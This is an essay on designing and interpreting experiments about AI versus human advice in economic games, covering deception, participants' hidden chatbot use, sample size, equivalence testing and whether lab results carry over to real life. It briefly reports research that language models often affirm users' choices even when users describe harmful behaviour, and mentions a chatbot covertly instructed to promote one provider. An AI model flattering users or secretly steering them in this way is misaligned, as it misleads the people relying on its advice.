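Comparisons between human and AI advice depend on participants believing what the researchers say about the advisor. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, everyone read a truthful statement that the study involved no deception. All the participants who chatted with the AI believed it was an AI, but only 64% of those advised by a person believed they had talked to a human. Only 60% of the human advisors believed they were advising a human.

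Disbelief shrinks any measured effect of the label. Suppose being told that the advisor is human raises giving by £5 among people who believe it and has no effect on people who don't. Since 64% of participants believed the label, the experiment would find an average effect of 0.64 × £5 = £3.20. The comparison between AI advice and no advice doesn't have this problem, since nobody doubted the AI label.

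Maier and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the believers and again found no difference in donations. This helps but doesn't settle the question, because they asked about belief after the chat, so the believers may be people whose advisors were unusually friendly or talkative. Also, only about 96 of the 150 people advised by a human were believers. However, among believers, the AI and human arms no longer differed significantly in how annoying or exaggerated participants found the advisor, or in how much they thought the advice had changed their mind. Holding sessions in a laboratory, where participants see one another arrive, would probably reduce the doubt more than another written assurance.

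Experimental economists have a rule against deceiving participants, largely because people who expect lies stop responding to the actual experiment. De Quidt and colleagues warn that their bounding method also depends on this rule, because it fails if participants routinely second-guess what researchers say. They made sure each of their weak messages was true, since they did expect people who read the message with "more" in it to give more.

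The rule usually forbids false statements but allows researchers to leave things out. On this reading, Aharon and colleagues followed it when they did not tell half of their advised participants about the chatbot's bias. Greubel and colleagues' arm with a "neutral" advisor is harder to defend, because they had instructed that chatbot to promote one provider. An experimenter who needs a biased advisor can tell everyone beforehand that some advisors have instructions to favour a particular choice. This is honest but makes participants warier, so the experiment then measures how advice affects people who have been warned.

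### Chatbots that the researchers did not supply

Online participants can open another tab and ask their own chatbot what to do. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a summer 2024 survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero in which around a third of participants on the platform Prolific said they had used language models to answer open-ended questions. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports earlier estimates of 5% to 35%.

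These figures mostly concern written answers. The share of people who use a chatbot may be lower in a simple game, where they only have to pick a number between 0 and 20. It may be higher now that chatbots have spread since 2024, especially in games with complicated payoffs, where people have a good reason to ask for help.

If a share c of the no-advice arm consults a chatbot that has the same effect as the one under test, then

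observed effect = (1 − c) × true effect

If a third of the unadvised participants get the same advice from an outside chatbot, a true effect of 6 tokens would look like 4. The bias is harder to predict if the outside chatbot gives different advice. In Atella-Suri and Kube's public goods game, for example, ChatGPT nearly always recommended contributing nothing. If some unadvised participants followed such a recommendation, their group's average contribution would fall, and a tested chatbot with no effect would appear to raise contributions.

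Hidden AI use can also spoil the human-advice arm. A person paid to advise a stranger may paste in a chatbot's answer, in which case researchers are comparing AI advice with AI advice. Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with AI were more uniform and more positive, which could make the human advice look more like the AI's. Some participants who doubted that their advisor was human may have received advice written by a chatbot.

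Researchers can't always detect when participants use AI. *A Penny for Your Prompts* tested ways of detecting and reducing AI use with 250 people recruited in July and August 2025, and recorded what they typed, where they clicked and how they moved the mouse. Such records can reveal a pasted paragraph but not a question typed into a phone. Veselovsky and colleagues found that asking people not to use language models, or showing the instructions as images that are awkward to copy, reduced use but didn't eliminate it.

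A supervised laboratory session can prevent most outside help. In an online study, researchers can at least ask participants at the end whether they used any, and promise that the answer won't affect payment. They should ask participants in every arm, because outside help distorts the comparison most when unadvised people look for help that advised people already have.

### Small payments

Many of these experiments pay bonuses of a dollar or two, and people might take advice more or less seriously if more money were at stake. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat, 2025) compared real and hypothetical payments with 1,195 online participants and reported unexpected differences, so researchers shouldn't assume that payment is irrelevant. A small payment also doesn't seem to stop participants from doing what they think the researchers want. De Quidt and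 colleagues sent participants messages hinting at the choice they hoped to see, and people responded about as much with real money as with hypothetical money.

The clearest evidence that payment changes how people use AI comes from trivia questions. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants earned $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

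The table covers the last two experiments, in which a reminder of the payment rule appeared with every question. Participants could request AI advice in one experiment and received it automatically in the other.

| | Correct, unpaid | Correct, paid | Declined, unpaid | Declined, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (first experiment) | 28% | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| AI on request | 11% | 16% | 2% | 8% |
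| No AI (second experiment) | 27% | 27% | 35% | 39% |
| AI shown automatically | 7% | 14% | 1% | 7% |

Payment made people rely on the AI less. They requested its advice for an average of 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27, and payment increased correct answers among those with access to AI. But they still trusted it far too much. With automatic advice, paid participants got 14% right and 79% wrong, which works out to a loss of about 39 cents over six questions, compared with about 4 cents for paid participants without AI.

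This suggests that unpaid experiments exaggerate how much people follow bad factual advice, but higher stakes might not weaken the effect of advice about sharing. Payment in the film quiz rewards people for doubting a wrong answer. A dictator game has no correct answer, and raising the stakes changes how much money people keep or give up by following the advice. Giving half costs 50 cents when the endowment is $1 and $50 when it is $100. Larger stakes might therefore make people less willing to follow advice to be generous and more willing to follow advice to keep the money, though the recipient's gain also grows.

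Marcoccia and colleagues' result should carry over better to games in which the advisor makes claims about other people. A claim such as "Most receivers return more than you send" is either true or false, and a sender with more money at risk has more reason to question it. Researchers could test both predictions by randomly varying both the stakes and the advice in a dictator game and a trust game. The quiz paid at most 60 cents, so it can't show what people do when a mistake would lose them a lot of money.

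### First choices, time and dropout

A provisional first choice doesn't seem to hold people back from changing their minds. In De Quidt and colleagues' repeated task, participants who had already made one choice responded to the strong messages about as much as people choosing for the first time. But those messages were blunt requests, and people may defend an earlier choice more stubbornly against an argument.

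Conversations also take time, and the extra minutes could make people more or less generous. In the donation experiment, human advice took 5.2 minutes on average and AI advice took 4.1, while people without advice had no chat. A longer chat doesn't necessarily mean more thought, since someone chatting with a slow typist spends much of the time waiting. Adjusting the results statistically for time spent is a poor solution because the advice affects how long people take. Giving the unadvised group a conversation of similar length on an unrelated subject is better, although that conversation may also put people in a friendlier mood.

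Dropout does more damage in live groups than in tasks people do alone. De Quidt and colleagues, whose participants worked alone, lost fewer than 2% of them. In the donation experiment, the researchers excluded 11 people who couldn't be matched with another human, which can't happen to someone assigned to a chatbot. In a group game, one player who leaves can also spoil the data from the rest of the group.

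Missing players could matter a lot in the flood game, where the analysis appears to leave out about 23% of the players with the personalised cooperative AI and 7% of the control group. It is plausible that the missing players in both arms would have contributed one token less than those who stayed, which would reduce the effect of that AI from 0.27 tokens to about 0.11. In the very unlikely worst case, where the missing players would all have contributed 0 in one arm and 10 in the other, the true effect could be anywhere from −1.5 to +1.5 tokens.

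In a single-round game, researchers can avoid most of this by collecting everyone's choices separately and matching the players later, so nobody has to wait for a partner. This isn't possible in repeated games, so researchers should instead wait until a full group has assembled before assigning it to an arm, and report how many people left each arm afterwards.

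## How many participants are needed

An experiment with too few participants can miss a real effect of advice, even if it is carefully designed. Some people donate a whole windfall and others keep it all, so the average in a small arm depends heavily on who is in it. Researchers therefore need to work out how many participants they need before they start.

### Power and the minimum detectable effect

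An effect is easier to detect if people otherwise behave alike. The standardised effect size, d, is the difference between two arms' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how far individuals typically are from their arm's average. If the standard deviation of giving is £20 and advice raises average giving by £5, d is 0.25.

Power is the probability that an experiment finds a statistically significant effect when there is a true effect of a given size. Vasilaky and Brock (2020), in *Power(ful) Guidelines for Experimental Economists*, note that researchers generally aim for 80%. With two equal arms and the usual 5% significance level, the number of participants needed per arm is

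n = 2 × (2.8 / d)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. A measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all experiments would fall short of that threshold by chance. With a true effect 0.84 standard errors larger, four in five would give a significant result.

Solving the same formula for d gives the minimum detectable effect, d = 2.8 × √(2/n), which is the smallest true effect that an experiment with n people per arm would probably detect. With 100 people per arm, it is about 0.4.

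*Power Rules* (Rainey, 2025) uses a multiplier of 2.5 instead of 2.8, which would require about 20% fewer people. The lower multiplier is for a one-sided test (1.645 + 0.84), which looks for an effect in only one direction. Such a test is a poor fit for ordinary AI advice, which could make people either more or less generous.

### What the donation experiment could detect

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* found no significant differences in donations between its three arms. The calculations below use the paper's published figures, but Maier and colleagues did not make these calculations.

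The 95% confidence interval for the 144 people with AI advice extends £3.90 either side of their average, so the standard error is about £2 and the standard deviation about £2 × √144 = £24. The other two arms give almost the same figure. With that standard deviation, the formula gives these numbers:

| True effect on donations | d | Participants per arm |
|---|---|---|
| £2.40 | 0.1 | 1,570 |
| £4.80 | 0.2 | 390 |
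| £7.20 | 0.3 | 175 |
| £12.00 | 0.5 | 63 |

People with AI advice gave £4.60 less than people without advice, a d of about 0.19. Reliably detecting a true effect of that size would take about 430 people per arm, but the experiment had 144 with AI advice and 129 without. It had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about £8, and about a 36% chance of detecting one of £4.60.

The minimum detectable effect describes a study's design and doesn't show which effects the results rule out. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of peer review, therefore reports the two separately. In the donation experiment, the confidence interval ran from about £10 less to £1 more, so an increase of £8 is very unlikely but a decrease of £8 remains plausible.

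Small experiments also overestimate the effects they detect. A difference between these two arms had to be at least £5.70 to be significant. If the true effect were £2.40, the experiment would have had about a 13% chance of detecting it, and any significant estimate would have been more than twice that size.

A researcher planning a follow-up should aim to detect the smallest effect that would matter rather than £4.60, because that estimate is very uncertain. For example, Babin and Chauhan's 8% increase in dictator giving corresponds to either £2.40 or £7.80 here, depending on what the percentage means. Detecting £2.40 would take about 1,570 people per arm, and detecting £7.80 would take about 150.

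### Asking everyone for a first choice

Researchers can reach the same statistical power with fewer participants by asking people, before they receive any advice, how much they would give. Much of the difference between someone who donates £10 and someone who donates £80 existed before the conversation, and adjusting for the first choice removes it from the comparison. If the first choice explains a share R² of the variance in final choices, the required number of participants is multiplied by 1 − R².

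In the donation experiment, R² was about 0.69 in the two arms where people made a first choice, so the 430 people needed per arm would fall to about 135. Adjusting for first choices cut the minimum detectable effect for the comparison between AI and human advice from about £7.80 to £4.40. But people who received no advice made only one choice, so the adjustment could not help test whether AI advice changes giving at all.

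Researchers should adjust for the first choice statistically instead of subtracting it from the final one, because adjustment can be more powerful (Brauer, 2018). The difference is small here because first and final donations were strongly correlated (about 0.83). With a correlation of only 0.3, subtraction would increase the variance by 40% compared with analyzing final donations alone, while adjustment would reduce it by 9%.

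The remedy is to ask for two choices in every arm and give participants who receive no advice a neutral task between them. This takes extra time and may change the effect. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) found little sign of such a change in six studies. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025), with a much larger sample of 13,163 people, found that measuring an opinion twice shrank effects by about 20% on average (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%).

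The gain in precision still outweighs the loss in effect size. In the experiments by Jordan and colleagues that most resemble a test of advice, where only some people received the treatment, effects shrank by 21% and standard errors fell by a median of 41%. If the effect of AI advice also shrank by 21%, the donation experiment would need about 215 people per arm instead of 135, still half the 430 needed without a first choice. Putting more questions between the two measurements did not reduce the shrinkage, so asking for the first choice just before the chat should not shrink the effect more than asking earlier would. However, these experiments measured political opinions, and people may respond differently when money is at stake.

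A more ambitious design has each person decide once with advice and once without, in random order. But people can't forget what a chatbot has told them, so advice in the first round can carry over into the second. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that an estimate combining both rounds is then biased by half the difference in average carryover between the two orders. Suppose advice lowers giving by £5, and people who receive it first still give £4 less when they later decide alone. If those who decide alone first carry nothing over, the combined estimate is a fall of only £3.

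Liu and Zhang also warn against testing for carryover and combining the rounds if none is found, because the carryover test usually has less power than the test for the treatment effect. The problem is easier to avoid if all participants first face the same choice without advice and are then randomly assigned to receive advice or not. Any effect of having already chosen is then more likely to be similar in every arm.

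### Players in the same group

The sample-size formula assumes that participants' choices are independent. In a repeated group game they are not, because players who see a low total may all contribute less in the next round. Let m be the number of players in a group and ρ the share of the variance in contributions that comes from differences between groups. The required number of participants is then multiplied by the design effect:

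1 + (m − 1)ρ

In the flood game, Møller and colleagues had 1,283 players in 307 groups, or about 4.2 per group. If ρ were 0.2, the design effect would be 1 + 3.2 × 0.2 = 1.64, and the players would provide as much information as about 780 independent people. That number would fall to about 500 if ρ were 0.5, and to 307, the number of groups, if everyone in a group always behaved identically.

Møller and colleagues compared individual contributions and did not describe any adjustment for grouping, so some of their results may look more certain than they are. This is least likely in the first round, because players had not yet seen what their group did. The concern therefore applies less to the finding that cooperative chatbots raised contributions at the start than to the claim that selfish advice kept working, which depends on later rounds.

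A rough check supports the claim about selfish advice. Groups with the personalised selfish chatbot met an average of 2.04 out of 5 targets, compared with 3.75 in the control arm. If each group counts as one observation and the spread is as wide as these averages allow, with every group meeting either all five targets or none, the difference is still about 3.8 standard errors from zero. Under the same assumptions, the difference from the control arm is 2.6 standard errors for the non-personalised selfish chatbot but only 1.4 for the non-personalised cooperative chatbot. Whether the cooperative chatbot's gain over the whole game is significant therefore depends on how much the groups actually varied.

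Adding groups helps more than enlarging them. When ρ is 0.2, a group of any size provides no more information than five independent people. Standard formulas overstate power when an experiment has few groups. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) had only 12 groups, so it simulated its planned analysis thousands of times instead of using a formula, and found that some comparisons could not detect even the largest effects it tried.

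### Supporting a claim of no effect

A result that isn't significant may mean that advice does nothing or that the experiment was too small to detect an effect. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, re-examined 135 claims of no effect from leading economics journals. Between 36% and 63% of the estimates behind those claims failed a lenient test of whether the effect was close to zero.

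In such an equivalence test, researchers decide which effects are too small to matter, such as anything between −£5 and +£5. They then test whether the effect is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. At a 5% significance level, the effect passes both tests if its 90% confidence interval lies within the limits.

One of Fitzgerald's lenient limits is 0.2 standard deviations, or about £4.80 in the donation experiment. The 90% interval for AI advice against no advice runs from about −£9.40 to +£0.20, so the experiment clearly doesn't support the claim that AI advice makes no difference. After adjustment for first choices, the interval for AI advice against human advice extends at most about £4.60 from zero. This is just inside the limit, although the published figures are too rounded to be sure.

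Researchers who choose the limits after seeing the results can make almost any estimate pass. Fitzgerald recommends asking independent experts or affected people for the smallest effect they would care about. In a study of advice on donations, researchers could ask a charity how large a fall in giving would worry it. If the true effect is zero, an experiment with limits of 0.2 standard deviations needs about 430 people per arm for an 80% chance of passing. It needs only about 135 per arm if first choices are as informative as these.

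A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. Maier and colleagues reported a Bayes factor of 2.4 to 1 in favour of no difference between AI advice and no advice. This figure depends on the effect sizes that the rival hypothesis predicts. They used a common default, which gives a 50% chance to effects larger than 0.71 standard deviations, or about £17. That is more than half of what unadvised people gave, so the rival hypothesis predicted the data poorly partly because it gave so much weight to implausibly large effects.

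If the rival hypothesis is instead that effects are centred on zero with a standard deviation of £5, the same data favour an effect by about 1.3 to 1. Neither ratio is strong evidence, but they point in opposite directions, so researchers should justify their rival hypothesis and report results for several versions of it.

### Registering the comparisons beforehand

An experiment with three arms and three games allows nine comparisons between pairs of arms. If advice has no effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. Dividing the significance level by nine controls this risk but requires about two thirds more participants for the same power.

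Researchers can avoid much of that cost by naming one main comparison and one main outcome in a public plan before they collect data. Vasilaky and Brock point out that such a plan also commits them to a sample size and discourages them from running dozens of tests and reporting only the one or two that succeed. For an experiment on advice, the plan should also specify the model, its instructions, the rules for excluding participants and any equivalence limits.

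Maier and colleagues registered their analysis of donations but not the Bayes factors. The number of tests also matters. In their chat analysis, they tested five features of participants' messages. The link between asking ethical questions and changing the donation had a p-value of 0.018 before correction for the five tests and 0.09 after.

### Sampling the advice as well as the people

Recruiting more readers cannot make up for having too few texts. People who read the same text are exposed to the same strengths and mistakes, so the design effect applies to them as it does to players who share a history in a group. Suppose 200 people read AI advice and ρ is 0.02. With 20 texts and 10 readers each, the design effect is 1.18, and the 200 readers provide about as much information as 170 independent people. With two texts and 100 readers each, the design effect is 2.98, and the readers provide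 only about as much information as 67 independent people.

Leib and colleagues' 20 texts per category therefore support a more general conclusion than the roughly two per game that Babin and Chauhan appear to have used. Even the fixed-message arm of the flood game used five versions of its message, shown in random order across the rounds.

The same principle applies when researchers test a model without human participants. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives a worked example in which sampling more answers per question reduced the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%.

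In a live chat, every participant receives different advice, so the donation experiment's 144 conversations sample the model's behaviour fairly well. But they all came from one model with one set of instructions, which included the example of Alice's near-even split. More conversations would make the estimate for that chatbot more precise, but wouldn't show how another chatbot would behave. ChatGPT and Gemini often gave opposite recommendations in Atella-Suri and Kube's games, so a claim about "AI advice" in general needs several models and several sets of instructions, with participants randomly assigned among them.

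## Whether choices in games predict behaviour outside them

A chatbot that lowers contributions in a laboratory game may or may not make its users less generous to colleagues, neighbours or charities. Economists were debating how well behaviour in games predicts everyday behaviour long before anyone tested AI advice.

### The dispute over laboratory generosity

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, argued that people may be more generous in a laboratory than outside it. In their model, a person chooses the action a with the highest value of

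M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

In Levitt and List's model, people consider both the value of the money they keep (W) and the moral value of the action (M). M depends on the stakes (v), the social norms that seem to apply (n) and scrutiny from other people (s). An experimenter controls the payoffs, but participants know that researchers are recording what they do, which may make a selfish choice feel worse than it would in private. Levitt and List also pointed to differences between experiments and everyday life in context and in how researchers select participants and tasks. Their model implies that money counts for more as the stakes rise, and Chicago Booth's *The Science of Economics* notes that games for small sums may therefore overstate altruism.

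The experimental economist Colin Camerer replied in 2011 that most experiments test general principles and don't try to imitate a particular setting. He also argued that laboratory and field results usually agree when the tasks and participants are closely matched. Al-Ubaydli and List answered in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* that nobody could draw strong conclusions until researchers had run more field experiments that bridge the lab and the field.

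It is hard to test whether the games predict outside behaviour partly because economists have never agreed on what they should predict. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals that used the games without field data. Of these, 34 named real settings to which the games should relate, 46 settings in total, including charity, taxation, tipping and the choice of tattoos. With so many possible settings, a researcher can explain a successful prediction by analogy with the game and dismiss a failed one as irrelevant to it.

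### Predicting what a person will do

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, compared many games with many situations rather than one game with one situation. They recruited 363 people in London for three sessions in one week. In the first session, participants reported how often they had done things like give to charity or carry a stranger's belongings. In the second, they played seven games, including dictator, trust and public goods games. In the third, they did an unrelated task, collected £30 in notes and coins, and met a research assistant on the way out.

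The assistant asked each person for one of five things. Of those asked to help carry boxes, 88% agreed, and of those asked to lend a phone, 70% did. The other three requests were for money, and the share who gave was 58% for a children's charity, 33% for an environmental charity and 50% for the laboratory's own research.

Choices in the games hardly predicted behaviour in the field situations or self-reports. According to LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, only one of the 40 correlations between a game decision and a field situation was statistically significant, and none remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The games predicted the self-reports only slightly better, with no correlation above 0.2. Yet many of the game decisions correlated with one another, so the games were measuring something consistent, at least within the laboratory.

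The published version, *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (2019), adds a review of earlier comparisons. About 40% of the correlations in those studies were statistically significant, and the average correlation was 0.14. At that level, the game choice accounts for about 2% of the variation in field behaviour (0.14² = 0.02). The true average may be lower, because researchers are more likely to publish their results when they find a correlation.

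The London experiment could easily have missed a correlation of 0.14 in any single pairing. Only 44 to 73 people faced each situation, and for half of the game decisions, only about half of them had played the relevant role. With 50 people, a true correlation must be about 0.39 to have an 80% chance of being detected. The boxes were an especially weak test, since only about six people refused to carry them. The 40 results are more informative together. Only one was significant, whereas on average five or six would have been if every true correlation were 0.14, and two if every one were zero. This suggests that the games predicted these situations even less well than the earlier literature implied, though the tests were not independent.

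### When prediction improves

*Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) showed that a game predicts donations much better when it resembles the situation in which people are asked to donate. Participants first made a dictator-game decision with about €5. A few days later, after another session, they crossed a university square where a woman with a bucket asked them to give to a medical or humanitarian cause. The researchers made the game more like this encounter in three steps. The two middle correlations below were calculated from the differences the paper reports.

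| Version of the game | Average gift | Correlation with donation in the square |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant receives the money | €1.38 | 0.21 |
| A charity receives it | €2.24 | about 0.18 |
| A charity receives it, and the giver earned it | €1.34 | about 0.58 |
| The same, with a collector asking in person | €1.21 | 0.65 |

Whether people had earned the money made by far the largest difference. When the experimenters simply gave them the €5, even those who later gave nothing in the square donated €1.96 on average. This suggests that donations from unearned money, including those in the £97 donation experiment, are a poor guide to what people would give from their wages.

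The high correlation for the last version is not very surprising, because the request in that game was almost the same as the one in the square. None of the changes made the game better at predicting a second behaviour, clicking through to information about volunteering. A realistic game therefore predicts behaviour in the situation it copies, but it doesn't measure generosity in general.

A second way to improve prediction is to measure both sides more than once. Whether someone lends a phone on a particular afternoon depends on their battery, their mood and whether they are late. These accidents weaken the correlation:

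observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of game × reliability of field measure)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects stable differences between people. Suppose the true correlation between choices in a game and behaviour outside it is 0.5, but one round of the game and one day of behaviour each have a reliability of 0.3. The observed correlation would be 0.15. Averaging seven rounds raises the reliability of the game measure to 0.75, and averaging 14 days raises that of the behaviour measure to 0.86, so the observed correlation rises to 0.40.

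Those numbers are invented, but researchers have used the design. In a separate project, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, tracked people's daily helpful acts for 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. A single game choice correlated weakly with a single act, but the games predicted behaviour much better as the researchers combined more acts and more rounds. The low average of 0.14 may therefore be due as much to one-off measurement as to the games themselves.

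### Whether the effect of advice carries over

All these correlations concern whether people who are generous in games are also generous outside them. An experiment on advice instead tests whether advice changes average behaviour, and its result can hold outside the game even if individual scores don't predict how each person behaves there.

Suppose four people would give 2, 2, 8 and 8 tokens in a game, and £3, £7, £3 and £7 respectively to a charity collector. The correlation between their gifts in the two settings is zero. If a chatbot's advice adds one token to each gift in the game and £1 to each gift to the collector, the correlation is still zero, but the game results correctly show that the advice raises giving.

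People who are generous in the game might also be generous outside the laboratory, while AI advice changes their choices only inside it, perhaps because they take the chatbot's recommendation as the researchers' wish. A version of the game in which choices correlate at 0.65 with real donations is therefore not necessarily a good test of how advice affects behaviour outside the laboratory.

The scrutiny that Levitt and List describe, like a demand effect, distorts an experiment on advice only if it affects advised and unadvised people differently. Being watched might make people more willing to follow advice to share and less willing to follow advice to keep the money. If so, a laboratory experiment would overstate the first effect and understate the second. Judd Kessler and Lise Vesterlund argued in 2015 that experimenters mostly hope to get the direction of an effect right and rarely claim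 to have its exact size. That standard is reasonable for studies of advice too, but getting even the direction right depends on choosing a game whose incentives match those of the behaviour being predicted. For example, finding that advice helps players coordinate in a stag hunt gives little reason to expect it to increase donations.

The direct test is to randomise the same advice in a game and in a field setting. Researchers could adapt the experiment in the square by having some participants play a dictator game and others meet the collector. A random half of each group would first talk about giving to a chatbot that uses the same model and instructions in both settings. Separate groups are safer because the advice could carry over from one setting to the other. Having everyone do both is still possible, since people who had played the earlier games gave about as much in the square as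 people who had not.

None of the experiments on AI advice described so far measured the effect of the same advice in both a game and a field setting. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% power takes about 390 people per arm, or 1,560 for two arms in each setting. If the true effect is that size in both settings, the chance that both results reach significance is only 64% (0.8 × 0.8). Detecting a difference of 0.2 between the two effects would take about 780 people per arm, or 3,100 in all.

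A cheaper first step is to test the advice in all four versions of the dictator game. If the advice has a similar effect whether people give away a windfall or their earnings, and whether they click a button or face a collector, the effect is more likely to hold outside the game. If the effect disappears when people have earned the money, there is little point in paying for the field experiment.

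### How everyday advice differs

Outside an experiment, people choose their own advisor and decide what to ask. Someone who wants permission to skip a friend's wedding can ask "How do I say no politely?" without asking whether to go. They can also try a second chatbot if they dislike the first answer. Advice probably changes behaviour less as a result, because people get more of the advice they already wanted.

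In a game, the experimenter tells the chatbot the payoffs, but in a real quarrel the chatbot learns only what one side reports. According to Stanford's (2026) account of research on sycophancy by Cheng and colleagues, models often affirmed users' choices even when users described harmful or illegal behaviour. Models are even more likely to agree with users who leave out their own part in a quarrel. Games with full and accurate instructions may therefore understate how often AI encourages selfishness in real conflicts.

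Outside games, the user usually knows the other person, and this changes the incentives. In a dictator game, the player never meets the recipient again, whereas a person who refuses to help a flatmate has to live with the consequences. Selfish advice may have less influence when the user can easily foresee those consequences. Advice about what others will do may also matter less, because the user has years of experience with this person.

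Finally, people return to the same chatbot for months. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated use over a shorter period, with 992 people who discussed relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. Their reported willingness to take its advice rose slightly, by about 0.08 standard deviations a day. They also became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, except in one of the three arms, where the AI drew on a questionnaire they had filled in beforehand.

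If people stop asking friends for advice, they lose advisors who are more likely than an AI to challenge them. But every group in Akbulut and colleagues' experiment used an AI, so the changes over the five days could partly reflect answering the same questions repeatedly. The experiment also measured attitudes and reported intentions, without requiring participants to give anything up.

### Following advice in real life

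The best evidence that people act on AI advice outside the laboratory comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 2,302 people, a representative sample of the UK, talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Even when the problem was very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

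People can follow advice without it changing what they do, which may explain why this seems hard to reconcile with the £97 experiment, in which advice made no detectable difference to donations. For example, if a chatbot recommends a walk to someone who was already going for one, that person follows the advice, but it has no effect. The 16-point gap between the groups doesn't show whether advice changed behaviour, because it compares how often people followed two different kinds of advice rather than how often advised and unadvised people took the same action.

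People were more likely to report following advice that surprised them, which suggests some real influence, since they are unlikely to have already planned to act on it. But this is a correlation, and it relies on reports from participants who may have wanted to seem consistent or cooperative. Much personal advice also requires little sacrifice and benefits the user directly, so a person may accept a chatbot's exercise plan and still ignore its suggestion to give money away.

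To measure the effect of the advice, researchers could have the AI write a specific recommendation for each participant after a neutral interview, but show it to only a random half. Later, they would ask all the participants whether they had done what the AI recommended. If 70% of those who saw their recommendation had done so, compared with 60% of those who didn't see it, the advice would have raised the share by 10 percentage points, even though 70% of those who saw it could truthfully say they had followed it.

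The advice brought no lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared (−0.02 on the researchers' combined well-being score, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). People who followed the advice reported greater improvements than people who did not, but so did those who followed advice about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues did not include a group that had no conversation, so they couldn't tell whether either kind of chat was better than none.

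They also measured only the user's well-being. Someone who follows advice to stop lending money to a brother may feel no different while the brother is much worse off. An experiment on cooperation would have to follow up with the brother as well.

### Other people and other countries

Most experiments on AI advice recruited students or online participants from a few rich countries. Such samples can give a misleading level of generosity but the right effect of advice, just as a person's score in a game can fail to predict their behaviour outside it even though the effect of advice carries over. *From the Field to the Lab* (Frigau, Medda and Pelligra, 2019) took dictator games first played by a representative sample and repeated them with laboratory participants. The two groups showed a similar overall pattern, with exceptions where giving was costly.

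The effect of AI advice will differ between populations if some people respond to it more than others. In Luettgau and colleagues' experiment, younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users were more likely to say they had followed the AI. Suppose advice changes giving by 6 tokens among experienced users and by 2 among everyone else. The average effect would then be 5.2 tokens in an online sample where 80% are experienced users, but 3.6 in a country where 40% are.

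Researchers can correct for this by reweighting their results, but only if they know which characteristics matter and have enough people of each kind in the sample. Reweighting a British sample can't show how advice works in countries where people have different expectations of strangers, and a Google DeepMind study of AI manipulation found that effects varied between countries.

### From one choice to a whole population

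Even an accurate estimate for one person may be a poor guide to what happens when millions use the same advisors, because people respond to one another. Suppose each person contributes a fixed amount plus s tokens for every token that others contribute on average. If advice directly changes the average contribution by D, the total change after everyone has adjusted is

D / (1 − s)

In Atella-Suri and Kube's public goods game, people contributed about 0.7 tokens more for each extra token they expected from others. At that rate, a direct rise of 0.3 tokens leads others to add 0.21, which leads to a further 0.15, and so on until the total rise reaches 1 token. A fall would grow in the same way. An effect too small for most experiments to detect could therefore matter a lot in a community of conditional cooperators.

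In other situations people do less when others do more, as some players did in the flood game once the group had passed its target. If s is −0.5, the same direct rise of 0.3 leads to a total rise of only 0.2. This calculation assumes that everyone sees what others contribute, responds to the same degree and can still raise or lower their own contribution. It also treats the 0.7 as a causal response, although it is only an association between expectations and choices.

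Repeated interaction can also change habits in ways that a single choice doesn't reveal. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment by Shirado and colleagues in which pairs of people steered robotic vehicles remotely, sometimes with automated help. The researchers recorded who gave way over successive rounds and what drivers did after the help was switched off. This revealed effects on reciprocity that they would have missed by measuring only immediate performance.

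### When AI judges other people

Advice can affect cooperation without telling anyone whether to cooperate. For example, people ask chatbots whether someone else behaved badly, and the answer may influence whom they help later. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) examined this possibility by combining the judgements of 21 language models with a simulation.

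Each model first received 43,200 short descriptions of a donor who either helped or refused to help someone with a good or bad reputation, and had to label the donor good or bad. Nearly all the models labelled donors good for helping a person with a good reputation and bad for refusing, but their labels differed when the person had a bad reputation. The table shows four simple rules for those cases and how often simulated people cooperated under each.

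| Rule | Helping a bad person | Refusing a bad person | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image score | Good | Bad | 51% |
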